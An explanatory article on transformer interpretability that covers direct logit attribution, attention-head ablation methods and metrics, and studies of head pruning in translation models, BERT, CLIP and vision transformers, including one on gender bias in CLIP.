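# How attention heads and layers shape class predictions in transformers: masking methods and the maps they produce

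## How a transformer turns attention into a class score

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors and mixes information between them in each layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models and many image classifiers now use it. A transformer that classifies images or texts outputs one score per class. Each score is roughly a sum of contributions from many small units called attention heads and a few other parts of the network. For a given photograph, some heads raise the score for "cat", some lower it, and some do neither. Researchers try to identify each head's effect by switching heads off and measuring how the scores change.

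### Tokens and the class token

Transformers work on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length, which is 768 numbers in the ViT-Base (Vision Transformer) model. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

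The model adds a class token, or CLS, to the 196 patch tokens. CLS starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it initially holds no information about the picture. All the image information it holds at the end came from the patches through attention. The classifier uses only the final state of this token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, accordingly describe CLS as where class-related features accumulate. Language models that generate text usually have no class token. They predict the next token from the final state at the last position, so their "classes" are the vocabulary entries, but the algebra is the same.

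### Attention, heads and layers

Each attention head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by them yields a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for the pair, and the higher the score, the more of the second token's value the head carries over to the first. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all tokens at once as

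Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Without it, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, softmax would saturate and training would slow down.

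The table of weights that comes out of the softmax is the attention matrix. With 196 patches and CLS it has 197 rows and 197 columns, and each row lists how much one token draws from every token, itself included. In the last layer only the CLS row can affect the class score, because the other rows update tokens that the classifier never reads. In earlier layers every row can matter. (The literature disagrees on vocabulary here. Li and colleagues use "source" for the token of the row, whereas Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use it for the token that the information comes from.)

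A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads, and the largest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained has 32 layers of 16 heads. In the original description, a layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the output matrix and adding up the results. This form lets us treat each head as making a separate contribution to the layer's output. It also separates the attention matrix, which determines which tokens information moves between, from the value and output matrices, which determine what information moves.

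A feedforward block (called an MLP in many papers) follows the attention heads. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map to each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens. One round of attention and one feedforward block make up a layer.

### The running sum

Neither step overwrites what came in. Each adds its output to the token's existing vector, and Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. For the class token, the state at the top of the network is therefore

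z = z₀ + Σ aₗₕ + Σ mₗ

Here z₀ is the starting vector, aₗₕ is what head h in layer l added to the class token, and mₗ is what the feedforward block in layer l added.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the sum further. They write each head's term as a sum over tokens, in which each token contributes its attention weight times a transformed copy of its vector. These contributions can then be grouped by head, layer or patch. The paper studies CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. When the researchers replaced the direct terms of all the feedforward blocks with their averages over a large image collection, accuracy fell by one to three percentage points (from 77.95 to 76.30 per cent in the largest model). Among the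 attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. The other parts may still be needed, because the experiment left in place everything that later layers had computed from them.

Later papers extend the same decomposition to other models, with some limits. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the formula does not apply directly to transformer variants that restrict attention to windows or grids of patches. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) uses it for a convolutional version of CLIP, which pools the image with a single attention layer at the end.

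### Logits, margins and maps

To get class scores, the classifier takes the dot product of z with one learned weight vector per class:

cat logit = w(cat) · z + b(cat)

A logit is the raw score of a class, before a softmax over the classes turns the scores into probabilities. Since z is a sum, the logit is a sum too, and the term w(cat) · aₗₕ is that head's direct contribution to the cat logit, meaning its contribution through the residual stream alone. Masking the head also changes what later layers compute, so the full effect of masking can differ from this term.

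Normalisation complicates this. In ViT, layer normalisation stands between z and the classifier. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Every step except the division can be written as part of the sum, but the divisor depends on all the terms together. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation while the model processes an image and then treat both as constants, so the terms add up correctly for that image. A term still only approximates the effect of removing it, because removing a large head changes the divisor and therefore every other term. The 2017 design is harder to decompose because it normalises the running total after every block, so an early head's term is rescaled many times before it reaches the classifier.

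Softmax depends only on differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog give a cat probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 8 and 6. A head that adds 5 to both logits therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though it raises the cat logit. For this reason, the useful quantity is usually the logit margin, which is the logit of one class minus the logit of a rival. A head's direct contribution to the margin between cat and dog is (w(cat) − w(dog)) · aₗₕ. With only two classes, the probability of cat is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

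Another advantage of margins is that contributions to them add up, unlike contributions to a probability. Increasing the margin by 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the margin starts at 0, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 if it starts at 4.

For any number of classes, class-specific signal is the part of an internal state that raises or lowers one class's logit relative to the others. A simple way to compute it is to subtract the average logit over all classes from that class's logit. A head-by-class map is a table with heads as rows, classes as columns and an importance score in each cell. For ViT-Base and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the table has 144,000 cells. The score may be the head's direct contribution or the change caused by masking the head, and the two can disagree.

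### Why a large attention weight can mean little

A token's contribution to the class score through an attention head is its attention weight times the effect of its value vector on the logit. A plot of the attention matrix shows only the weight, so bright cells over a cat's ears can look like an explanation without showing how much the ears contributed. The textbook *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) still credits the weights with "some interpretability". For example, a patch of sky might have a weight of 0.9 and a value vector that would add 0.1 to the cat-minus-dog margin at full weight, while an ear has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that would add 3. The sky then contributes 0.09 and the ear 0.30.

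Such cases are common in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured weights and value vectors in the language model BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, had very large weights, but the larger its weight, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Tokens of this kind are now called attention sinks. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), and in vision transformers background patches can also be sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, across five open-weight models, the value vector at the sink is three to ten times shorter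 than a typical one in the same head.

The direction of a value vector matters as well as its length. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) defines a token's contribution to an attention layer's output as the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. Like attention weights, these contributions add up to 1, but they can be negative. The researchers ranked tokens in four language models by this measure and by three simpler ones, deleted the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens, and measured how much worse the models predicted text. The full product identified important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. The researchers excluded sinks from the main test because deleting them distorts the comparison. They argue that sinks actively damp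 the output, because their values point against those of other tokens.

In some vision-language models, which answer questions about images, image tokens can receive much of the attention but have little effect on accuracy. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of these models. In seven, a few image tokens outside the object in question, called sinks, held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. In four of those seven, redirecting that attention by editing the sinks' keys changed accuracy by at most three points. The three Gemma-4 models were the exception. Their image sinks have values of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers, so a bright spot on an attention plot means something different in those models.

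None of these measurements covers the last step, from a head's output to a class score. A value vector can be long and aligned with the head's output but still be at right angles to w(cat) − w(dog), so that it contributes nothing directly to that margin. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how doubts about attention weights, which built up from 2019, led researchers to move from reading weights to changing them. One early finding was that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Kadem and Zheng still consider attention plots useful as a source of hypotheses, which seems right as long as someone then tests them.

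### A two-class example

A toy classifier makes the bookkeeping concrete. It has two classes, cat and dog, and two layers with two heads each: A1 and B1 in the first layer, A2 and B2 in the second. For one photograph of a cat, the direct contributions to the margin, cat minus dog, are these:

| Component | Direct contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Head A1 | +0.5 |
| Head B1 | 0.0 |
| Head A2 | +2.0 |
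| Head B2 | −0.8 |
| Everything else | +0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

"Everything else" covers the starting vector of the class token, the two feedforward blocks and the classifier's constants. A margin of 2.0 gives a cat probability of 0.88. A2 alone contributes as much as the whole margin, while B2 pushes towards dog even though the classifier correctly predicts cat. B1's zero could have several explanations. For example, the head might add almost nothing to the class token, or it might add a large vector that raises both logits equally. These cases can't be distinguished from the table.

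## Removing one head at a time

A table of direct contributions leaves out how removing a head would change what later layers compute. To include that effect, researchers replace the head's output with a neutral value, rerun the rest of the model and compare the scores.

### The procedure

The steps are the same for images and texts:

1. Run the intact model on an input and store the logit of every class.
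2. Choose one head and replace its output, at every token, with a neutral value.
3. Recompute everything that comes after the head, without changing any weights.
4. Subtract the new logits from the stored ones, which gives one number per class.
5. Put the head back and repeat with the next head, then with the next input.
6. Average the numbers over the inputs of each class and enter the averages in the map.

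In symbols, the cell for head h and class c is

E(h, c) = average over inputs x of class c of [ s(x) − s₋ₕ(x) ]

where s is the score of class c in the intact model and s₋ₕ is the same score with head h masked. A positive cell means that the score falls when the head is gone, so the head supports the class. (Some papers subtract the other way round, so it is worth checking the sign before reading a map.)

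The last step involves an easily overlooked choice of which photographs to average over. Suppose a head adds 1 to the cat logit on every photograph, including those of dogs. If its effect is averaged over only the cat photographs, the head looks like a cat detector, although it only gives the classifier a constant preference for "cat". A separate average of its effect on the cat logit over the dog photographs would reveal this.

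A head's effects can also cancel when averaged across inputs. A head that adds 2 to the margin on half of the cat photographs and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, had this problem with a related importance score and found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging. But absolute values discard the sign, which distinguishes a head that supports a class from one that opposes it. It seems safer to keep the signed average and report the spread across inputs next to it.

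One masked run yields the logits of all classes, so it fills one row of the map for that input. A full map for ViT-Base takes 144 masked runs and one intact run per image, or 7.25 million runs for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Starting each masked run at the layer of the masked head saves some computation, because the outputs of earlier layers don't change. Kadem and Zheng note that the computation becomes prohibitive for large language models with thousands of heads, so studies often use smaller models such as BERT-base and GPT-2, whose results may not carry over to larger models.

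### The toy classifier again

The cat photograph from the two-class example had a margin of 2.0. Removing each of the four heads in turn gives this:

| Head removed | Direct contribution | Margin after removal | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +0.5 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| B1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A2 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| B2 | −0.8 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

A2 and B2 are in the last layer, so if the last feedforward block and the normalisation stay unchanged, removing either head changes the margin by exactly its direct contribution. Removing A2 leaves the classifier unable to choose between cat and dog, while removing B2 makes it more confident in the right answer.

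A1 is different because A2 takes A1's output as part of its input. Removing A1 eliminates its direct contribution of 0.5 and also reduces A2's contribution from +2.0 to +0.7, a further loss of 1.3. The margin falls to 2.0 − 0.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. A1's total effect is therefore 1.8, nearly as large as A2's, even though its direct contribution is small.

Removing B1 leaves the margin at 2.0, so on this photograph no later component depended on its output either (or several did and the resulting changes cancelled out).

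Unlike direct contributions, total effects do not add up to the margin. The four direct contributions sum to 1.7, and the 0.3 from everything else brings the margin to 2.0. The four total effects sum to 3.0 because they count the 1.3 that A1 contributes through A2 twice, once for each head. It therefore makes little sense to say, based on single removals, that a head "accounts for 60 per cent of the prediction".

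### What to put in place of the head's output

The procedure does not define "neutral", and the choice can change the map a great deal.

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, which needs no data. Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a variable that is normally 1, and set it to 0 for the head under test. But a head may add nearly the same vector to every input. Later layers learned their weights with that vector present, so it works as a fixed offset. Suppose a head adds between 1.7 and 2.3 to the cat-minus-dog margin on every photograph. Replacing its output with zero lowers the margin by about 2.0, so the head looks vital. Replacing it with its average output changes the margin by at most 0.3, which is all the head contributes to distinguishing photographs.

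Removing the offset can also put the later layers in states that never occurred in training. Kadem and Zheng count this among the method's main weaknesses, because a drop in performance may come from the artificial state and have little to do with the head's normal role. They add that substituting the mean only partly solves the problem, since unusual inputs still produce unusual states.

For mean replacement, researchers run the model over a reference collection, average the head's output, and insert that average in every masked run. This keeps the head's fixed offset and removes only the part of its output that varies between inputs. But the average may not resemble any output the head actually produces. If a head contributes +1 to the margin on every cat and −1 on every dog, its mean contribution over a balanced collection is 0, and later heads that respond to either signal receive neither.

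The result also depends on which collection of photographs the mean is taken over. With nine dogs for every cat, the same head has a mean of −0.8, so replacing its output with the mean on a cat photograph pushes the classifier towards dog. A mean over cat photographs only would leave the head's cat signal in place, so the map would show almost no effect even though the head separates the two classes perfectly.

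A third option is to replace the head's output with its output on another input. The head really produces this vector, but the combination is unusual because one head now carries information about a dog while the rest of the network carries information about a cat. The result also depends on the donor. If A2 contributes −2.0 on a dog photograph, inserting that output into the cat run takes the margin from 2.0 to −2.0, twice the change that zero gives. A second cat photograph as donor might change nothing. This dependence makes the option useful for narrow questions, for example with two photographs that differ only in the animal. For a general map, one would average the results over many donors. If the margin were a linear function of the head's output, that average would equal the result of mean replacement, but the nonlinear steps in later layers make the two differ.

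All three replacements also change the divisor in the final normalisation. If the divisor falls by 10 per cent, every other component's term grows by about 11 per cent.

Which of the three values to use depends on the purpose. Zero is reasonable for testing whether one can delete a head to save computation. The mean or a value from a donor image seems better for explaining why the model chose cat over dog on a given photograph, because a constant offset does not help explain that choice. I would not trust a cell that has opposite signs under two replacements.

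### How to measure the change

Many studies record something other than the difference in logits.

The probability of the true class is easy to understand, but it barely changes with the margin when the model is already confident. An average over many photographs therefore mostly reflects the borderline ones, and a class that the model recognises easily can get an almost empty column even if several heads contribute heavily to it. This is defensible if the aim is to show where a head decides the outcome, which happens in borderline cases, but it does not measure how much the head contributes.

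The logit margin doesn't have this problem, but it requires a rival class, and the choice is not obvious among 1,000 classes. A sensible choice is the runner-up in the intact run, kept fixed throughout. Otherwise, removing the head may change the rival, and the two margins would no longer measure the same thing. A margin against one rival also misses a head that separates cats from foxes if the fox is not the chosen rival. Subtracting the average logit of all classes includes every rival but gives little weight to the few that matter.

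A divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) )

where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of class c with and without the head, and the sum runs over all classes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It therefore catches changes in any class, but it has no sign and can't show whether a head worked for or against cat. Since it uses probabilities, it also shrinks when the model is confident.

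Per-class accuracy is the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly. It is the measure closest to practical use, but also the coarsest. Removing A1 from the toy classifier cuts the margin by nine tenths, but accuracy does not change because the answer is still cat. Per-class accuracy can also mislead about what a head does. A head that pushes every image towards "nurse" raises the accuracy for nurses, and the errors it causes appear only in the accuracy of the other classes.

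These measures can disagree widely about how much the same removal matters. Removing A2 lowers the probability of cat from 0.88 to 0.50, and removing B2 raises it to 0.94. By the size of the change in the margin, A2 matters 2.5 times as much as B2. By the change in probability it matters about six times as much, and by the divergence (0.33 against 0.03, with natural logarithms) about twelve times. All three measures put the heads in the same order here, but the order can also change. Kadem and Zheng warn that accuracy, loss and perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) can give contradictory rankings of the same heads.

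### Translation models and BERT in 2019

Michel and colleagues set the output of each head to zero, one at a time, in two trained models. One translated English into French, and its encoder, which processes the source sentence, had 6 layers of 16 heads. The other was BERT, with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely the output overlaps with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact translation model scored 36.05.

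Removing a single encoder head changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in four of those cases BLEU rose. The largest drop was 0.53 and the largest significant rise was 0.24. At the threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 tests would pass by chance alone, so the count of eight may be slightly too high. In BERT, too, removing a single head barely changed accuracy in most cases. The effects partly carried over to other data. For both models, the effect of removing a head on one test set had a correlation above 0.5 with the effect on a second, quite different set.

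Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". A head can be dispensable only as long as others remain that perform the same function. When they removed all but the best head from a single layer, performance fell little for most layers, and in BERT it never fell significantly. But the translation model lost 13.56 BLEU points when they did this to the last layer connecting its decoder, which writes the translation, to its encoder. They also removed heads cumulatively across the whole model. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. A gradient-based estimate of each head's effect was better for choosing which heads to remove than the results of the single removals.

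Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reached much higher numbers in the same year with a different method. They worked with translation models whose encoders had 48 heads, and gave every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They then continued training with the objective

loss = translation loss + λ · Σ ( 1 − P(gateᵢ = 0) )

where the sum is the expected number of open gates and λ sets the price of keeping a head open. During training the gates take random values, and the model learns the distribution for each gate. By the end, nearly every gate was almost certainly fully open or fully closed. On English–Russian news and similar text, 38 of the 48 encoder heads could go for a loss of 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, 44 could go for a loss of 0.25.

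Voita and colleagues also examined what the heads attended to. Some attended to a neighbouring word at least 90 per cent of the time, some linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. The heads with positional and grammatical roles were removed last, which is decent evidence that those roles matter for translation.

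The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could adapt, and the result does not show that the original model used only ten of its heads. Voita and colleagues found that as heads disappeared, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Michel and colleagues changed no weights, which is probably a large part of why their translation model tolerated so much less pruning. Their experiment is the better guide to how a given model computes its answers, while the gating experiment shows how few heads suffice for the task after some retraining.

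Neither study reports results by class. BLEU and overall accuracy give the map only one column, where a head that fixes the prediction for ten examples of one class but causes errors on ten of another would get a zero.

### 144 removals in an image model

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) masked each of the 144 heads in the image encoder of Chinese-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions. They tested how well the model found the right image for a caption in a validation set of 1,000 image–text pairs. Their measure was mean recall, which averages how often the right image ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten.

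Their masking is gentler than the methods above. They multiply the attention weights on all image patches by 0.1 and then rescale each row of the attention matrix so that it adds up to 1 again. How much this removes depends on the head. The patches' share falls from 50 to 9 per cent for a token that draws half of its information from CLS, but only from 90 to 47 per cent for a token that draws 10 per cent from CLS. Heads that attend almost entirely to patches therefore stay partly active, and their scores may understate the effect of full removal.

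The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9. Masking a single head produced values from 76.2 to 81.1, and both extremes came from heads in the last layer. Of the 144 maskings, 63 raised mean recall, but 49 of those raised it by 0.3 points or less. On 1,000 captions, a gain of 0.1 points is about three extra hits across the three recall counts, so many of these gains could be chance. The losses were more concentrated. Masking lowered mean recall by more than a point for eleven heads, seven of them in the last layer.

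To check whether the gains were real, Lin and colleagues masked all 63 heads whose individual removal had helped and tested the model on separate images. Mean recall on this test set rose from 81.1 to 82.6, so at least some of these heads harm retrieval. On the validation set, masking them together raised mean recall by 2.6 points, whereas the separate gains add up to about 17. Removing one head changes the effect of removing others, so results for single heads can mislead.

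Lin and colleagues then searched for better combinations with a genetic algorithm and with learned gates. With heads selected this way, ordinary CLIP also improved at retrieval, and its ViT-B version gained about one point of accuracy on ImageNet after they adapted the selection data to that task. But when they selected heads on ordinary photographs, the same technique made CLIP worse on pictures of program code, arithmetic and text for translation. The share of correct first results on these pictures fell from 17.1 to 14.6 per cent with the genetic algorithm. Whether a head is harmful depends on the task and the set of images, and Lin and colleagues suggest that some heads may hurt on one image and help on another.

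### Gender and occupation in CLIP

Retrieval still gives only one column, but Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) report changes for each class in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They used a CLIP model with 384 heads to classify 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. The intact model was right 64.3 per cent of the time but labelled 78.2 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 per cent of the male doctors.

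To find heads that might be responsible, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's output over the photographs of an occupation and compared the result with CLIP's text vectors for the occupation and for words such as "woman" and "man". They selected a head if its output aligned clearly better with one demographic group than with the others and was also somewhat related to the occupation. This left four heads in the last three layers, and they replaced each head's output with its mean over all the photographs.

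They describe making the replacement in the final sum of the heads' outputs, without recomputing later layers. The experiment therefore measures only direct contributions, not effects through those layers. This omission matters little for the suspect head in the last layer, which is followed only by a feedforward block and the final normalisation, but more for the two suspect heads two layers below.

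They measured bias with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when men and women of the same occupation get the same predictions. Replacing the four heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy to 64.72 per cent. As a control, they replaced four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. This left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy at 64.16 per cent. Without this control, one could not tell whether the bias fell because of these particular heads or because removing any four late heads blurs the model's predictions.

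The control is less decisive than it looks, however. Yasser and colleagues chose the selection rule's two thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs and keeping the one with the lowest V of those that did not reduce accuracy. They did no such search for the random sets. A fairer comparison would give random heads the same number of attempts, or test the four suspect heads on new photographs. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and point to other evidence, such as how predictions shifted within individual classes.

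Replacing all four heads together raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points for doctors and lowered it by 5.4 for nurses. Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender gap, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. The changes for doctors and nurses seem to have the same cause. If the heads push photographs of women in medical settings towards "nurse", they produce correct answers for many nurses and wrong ones for many doctors, and replacing them would reverse both effects. A map of logit margins would show this directly as the heads' contribution to the nurse logit minus the doctor logit.

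In the paper's results for single heads, one head in the last layer stands out. Replacing it alone raised the share of female doctors classified as doctors from 13.4 to 26.3 per cent, while the share for male doctors rose only from 37.2 to 38.3. With all four heads replaced, the female share was 29.6 per cent. Yasser and colleagues attribute 87 per cent of the reduction in V for doctors to this head. By the same calculation, the four heads together account for about 132 per cent, so the 87 per cent figure is better read as "most of the effect" than as a share.

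The same approach reduced age bias much less. Removing three suspect heads lowered the average V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222, and for guards, the occupation with the largest age gap, the bias grew slightly. Age bias may be spread over more heads, or the method of picking suspects may work poorly for it. Yasser and colleagues leave the question open.

### A regression task

Removal also works on models that predict numbers instead of classes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) studied a vision transformer trained on spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Each synthetic spectrogram contained a chirp, a tone that sweeps from one frequency to another, and the model had to estimate the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. The pictures also contained titles, axis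 labels and colour bars that were irrelevant to the task.

Bahador zeroed the query, key and value weights of each of the 144 heads in turn and measured the mean squared error of the predictions. Removing a head in the first three layers raised the error by 0.11 per cent on average, and removing one in the sixth layer raised it by 0.34 per cent. Attention plots showed several early heads attending to text, edges or the colour bar, and some heads from the fourth layer onwards attending only to the chirp, which may explain the difference.

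The threefold difference is small in absolute terms, since both effects are tiny. As Bahador notes, the early heads may be unimportant for the task, or other heads may make up for their absence, and removing one head at a time can't show which. The pattern also doesn't hold generally. In Chinese-CLIP, masking one head in the fourth layer reduced recall by 2.7 points, more than masking almost any head in the later layers. In Michel and colleagues' translation experiment, the encoder head whose removal hurt performance most was in the first layer.

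## Masking part of an attention matrix

Removing a whole head shows how much the head matters for a class, but not which of its connections are responsible. A head that supports "cat" might carry information from the patches to CLS, or it might only move information between patches, and another head later carries it to CLS. To tell these cases apart, researchers mask only part of the head's attention matrix.

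### The four regions

Splitting the rows (receiving tokens) and columns (supplying tokens) of the attention matrix into CLS and patches gives four regions:

| Region | Cells with 196 patches | What the region carries |
|---|---|---|
| CLS → CLS | 1 | CLS's own content, back into CLS |
| CLS → patches | 196 | Patch content into CLS |
| patches → CLS | 196 | CLS content into the patches |
| patches → patches | 38,416 | Patch content into the same or other patches |

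The arrow means "attends to", so information moves against it. In CLS → patches, the patches supply information and CLS receives it.

A head uses the same query, key and value matrices in all four regions, but the regions can still behave very differently because the normalisation before each attention step separates CLS from patch tokens. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared token vectors before and after normalisation on 1,000 images. In all the models they examined, normalisation lowered the cosine similarity between CLS and the patches to about zero or below, while the patches stayed similar to one another. Some vector entries are large only for patches or only for CLS, so the normalisation's learned scaling can act on each kind of token separately.

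CLS takes information directly from the image only through the CLS → patches region, and much of this seems to happen late. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the tokens of a CLIP model at every layer. CLS held less class information than the average ordinary patch in the middle layers, and held more only in the final layers. Much of the class-specific signal therefore probably builds up in the patches first, with the help of patches → patches.

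The role of patches → CLS is less certain. According to *FlowCut* (2025), CLS works as a relay. Patches in early layers attend mainly to their neighbours and to CLS, so information about distant parts of the image must reach them through CLS. *FlowCut* bases this on attention weights, not masking. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) zeroed the columns of influential tokens in an experiment on 5,000 ImageNet images, but left the CLS column alone because masking it caused a "massive drop" in performance. That column contains both CLS → CLS and patches → CLS, so either could be responsible for the drop.

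CLS → CLS is a single cell, but it can hold most of the weight in its row. It adds no new information from the image, and the more weight a head gives it, the less remains for the patches. In the first layer, this cell contributes only a fixed vector scaled by the attention weight, because CLS is still the same for every image.

### Dissecting heads in an image classifier

In 2023, Li and colleagues used these regions to examine four vision transformers. Their main model had 12 layers of 12 heads, and they ran it on 1,000 validation images from ImageNet. They used 50 images from each of the ten classes with the best predictions and the ten with the worst. They number layers and heads from 0, so layer 11 is the last.

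They removed one head at a time by setting its attention matrix to zero and scored the result in four ways. Two of the measures compare the final class probabilities P with the probabilities P₋ₕ after removal:

probability change = P(true class) − P₋ₕ(true class)

JSD = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(P₋ₕ‖M), where M = ½ · (P + P₋ₕ)

The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other two measures stop at the head's own layer and compare the output z of its attention step with the output z′ after removal:

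CLS distance = 1 − cos( z(CLS), z′(CLS) )

patch distance = average over patches i of 1 − cos( z(i), z′(i) )

Of the four measures, only the probability change has a sign.

Heads 4 and 9 of layer 0 were very important by both output measures across the 1,000 images. Bahador found the opposite in the spectrogram model, where removing heads from the first layers mattered least. The two layer measures also identified heads that the output measures missed, such as head 4 of layer 1, in which every patch attends to the patch above it. Removing this head changed the patch outputs of its layer considerably on nearly every image but barely changed the predictions.

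Li and colleagues attribute the difference to compensation by head 3 of layer 2, which has a similar pattern and could do the same job. They did not remove both heads together, which would have tested this explanation. A simpler possibility is that z, the output that the attention step adds to the residual stream, is small compared with the stream itself. Cosine distance ignores size, so z could change direction completely without much effect on the token.

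Li and colleagues defined six pruning modes to find out which region of the attention matrix makes a head important. Mode 0 leaves the head intact, mode 1 zeroes the whole matrix, and the other four zero one or more regions. They always masked CLS → patches and patches → CLS together because both describe the interaction between CLS and the patches.

They applied these modes to a photograph of a macaw, for which three heads were especially important:

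- In head 4 of layer 0, only masking patches → patches lowered the probability of "macaw". Each patch in this head attends almost entirely to itself. With the whole head removed, "macaw" dropped out of the model's top five classes.
- The importance of head 9 of layer 0 came from CLS → CLS.
- The importance of head 5 of layer 11 came from the links between CLS and the patches. CLS attended to four groups of patches, which covered the bird's blue wings.

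Li and colleagues asked why head 4 of layer 0 mattered so much when other heads also made patches attend to themselves. In the two similar heads they show, patches attended to themselves less strongly than in head 4 and less consistently from image to image.

Head 9 is in the first layer, so its CLS → CLS cell adds a fixed vector, scaled by the attention weight. That weight probably varies little, because the head's CLS attention had much the same pattern on all images. Zeroing the cell may therefore mostly remove a constant offset, which mean replacement would have left in place. The network may depend on this head without using it to distinguish macaws from other birds.

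The pruning modes also helped explain errors. For example, the model misclassified a photograph of an overskirt, and its top two answers were both kinds of fence. In head 9 of layer 11, CLS attended to the fences in the background. Removing this head sharply raised the probability of the correct class, and masking only its links between CLS and the patches had the same effect.

For another photograph, the model correctly chose "sunglass" but also gave "jersey" a high probability. Removing head 9 of layer 11, in which CLS attended to the face, lowered the probability of "sunglass". Removing head 10, in which CLS attended to the jersey, raised it. Since probabilities add up to 1, this increase could mean either that head 10 lowers the "sunglass" logit or that it only raises the "jersey" logit. Comparing both logits with and without head 10 would distinguish these cases.

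Li and colleagues acknowledge that they missed interactions between heads by removing one head at a time, which is the main limit of their study. One of the experts who tried their system at first thought that only the three macaw heads were important. Li and colleagues also left open whether head importance follows any pattern by class, so the macaw, overskirt and sunglass results describe only individual photographs.

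### What can reach the prediction from the last layer

In a classifier that uses only CLS, only the CLS row of the last layer's attention matrix can affect the class score. Masking patches → CLS in layer 11, the last layer, therefore leaves every logit unchanged, however large the masked weights are. Li and colleagues attribute the importance of head 5 in layer 11 to both CLS → patches and patches → CLS, but patches → CLS can't contribute in such a classifier, so the entire effect of masking both comes from CLS → patches.

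The same correction applies to the overskirt and sunglass photographs, because all the heads involved are in layer 11. The correction doesn't undermine the visual explanations, which rest on the CLS → patches weights. Li and colleagues observed that the patches → CLS weights of head 5 were "not noticeable", but in this layer their size makes no difference to the class scores. The same is true of the patches → patches weights, so the patch distance in layer 11 measures a change that cannot affect any class score.

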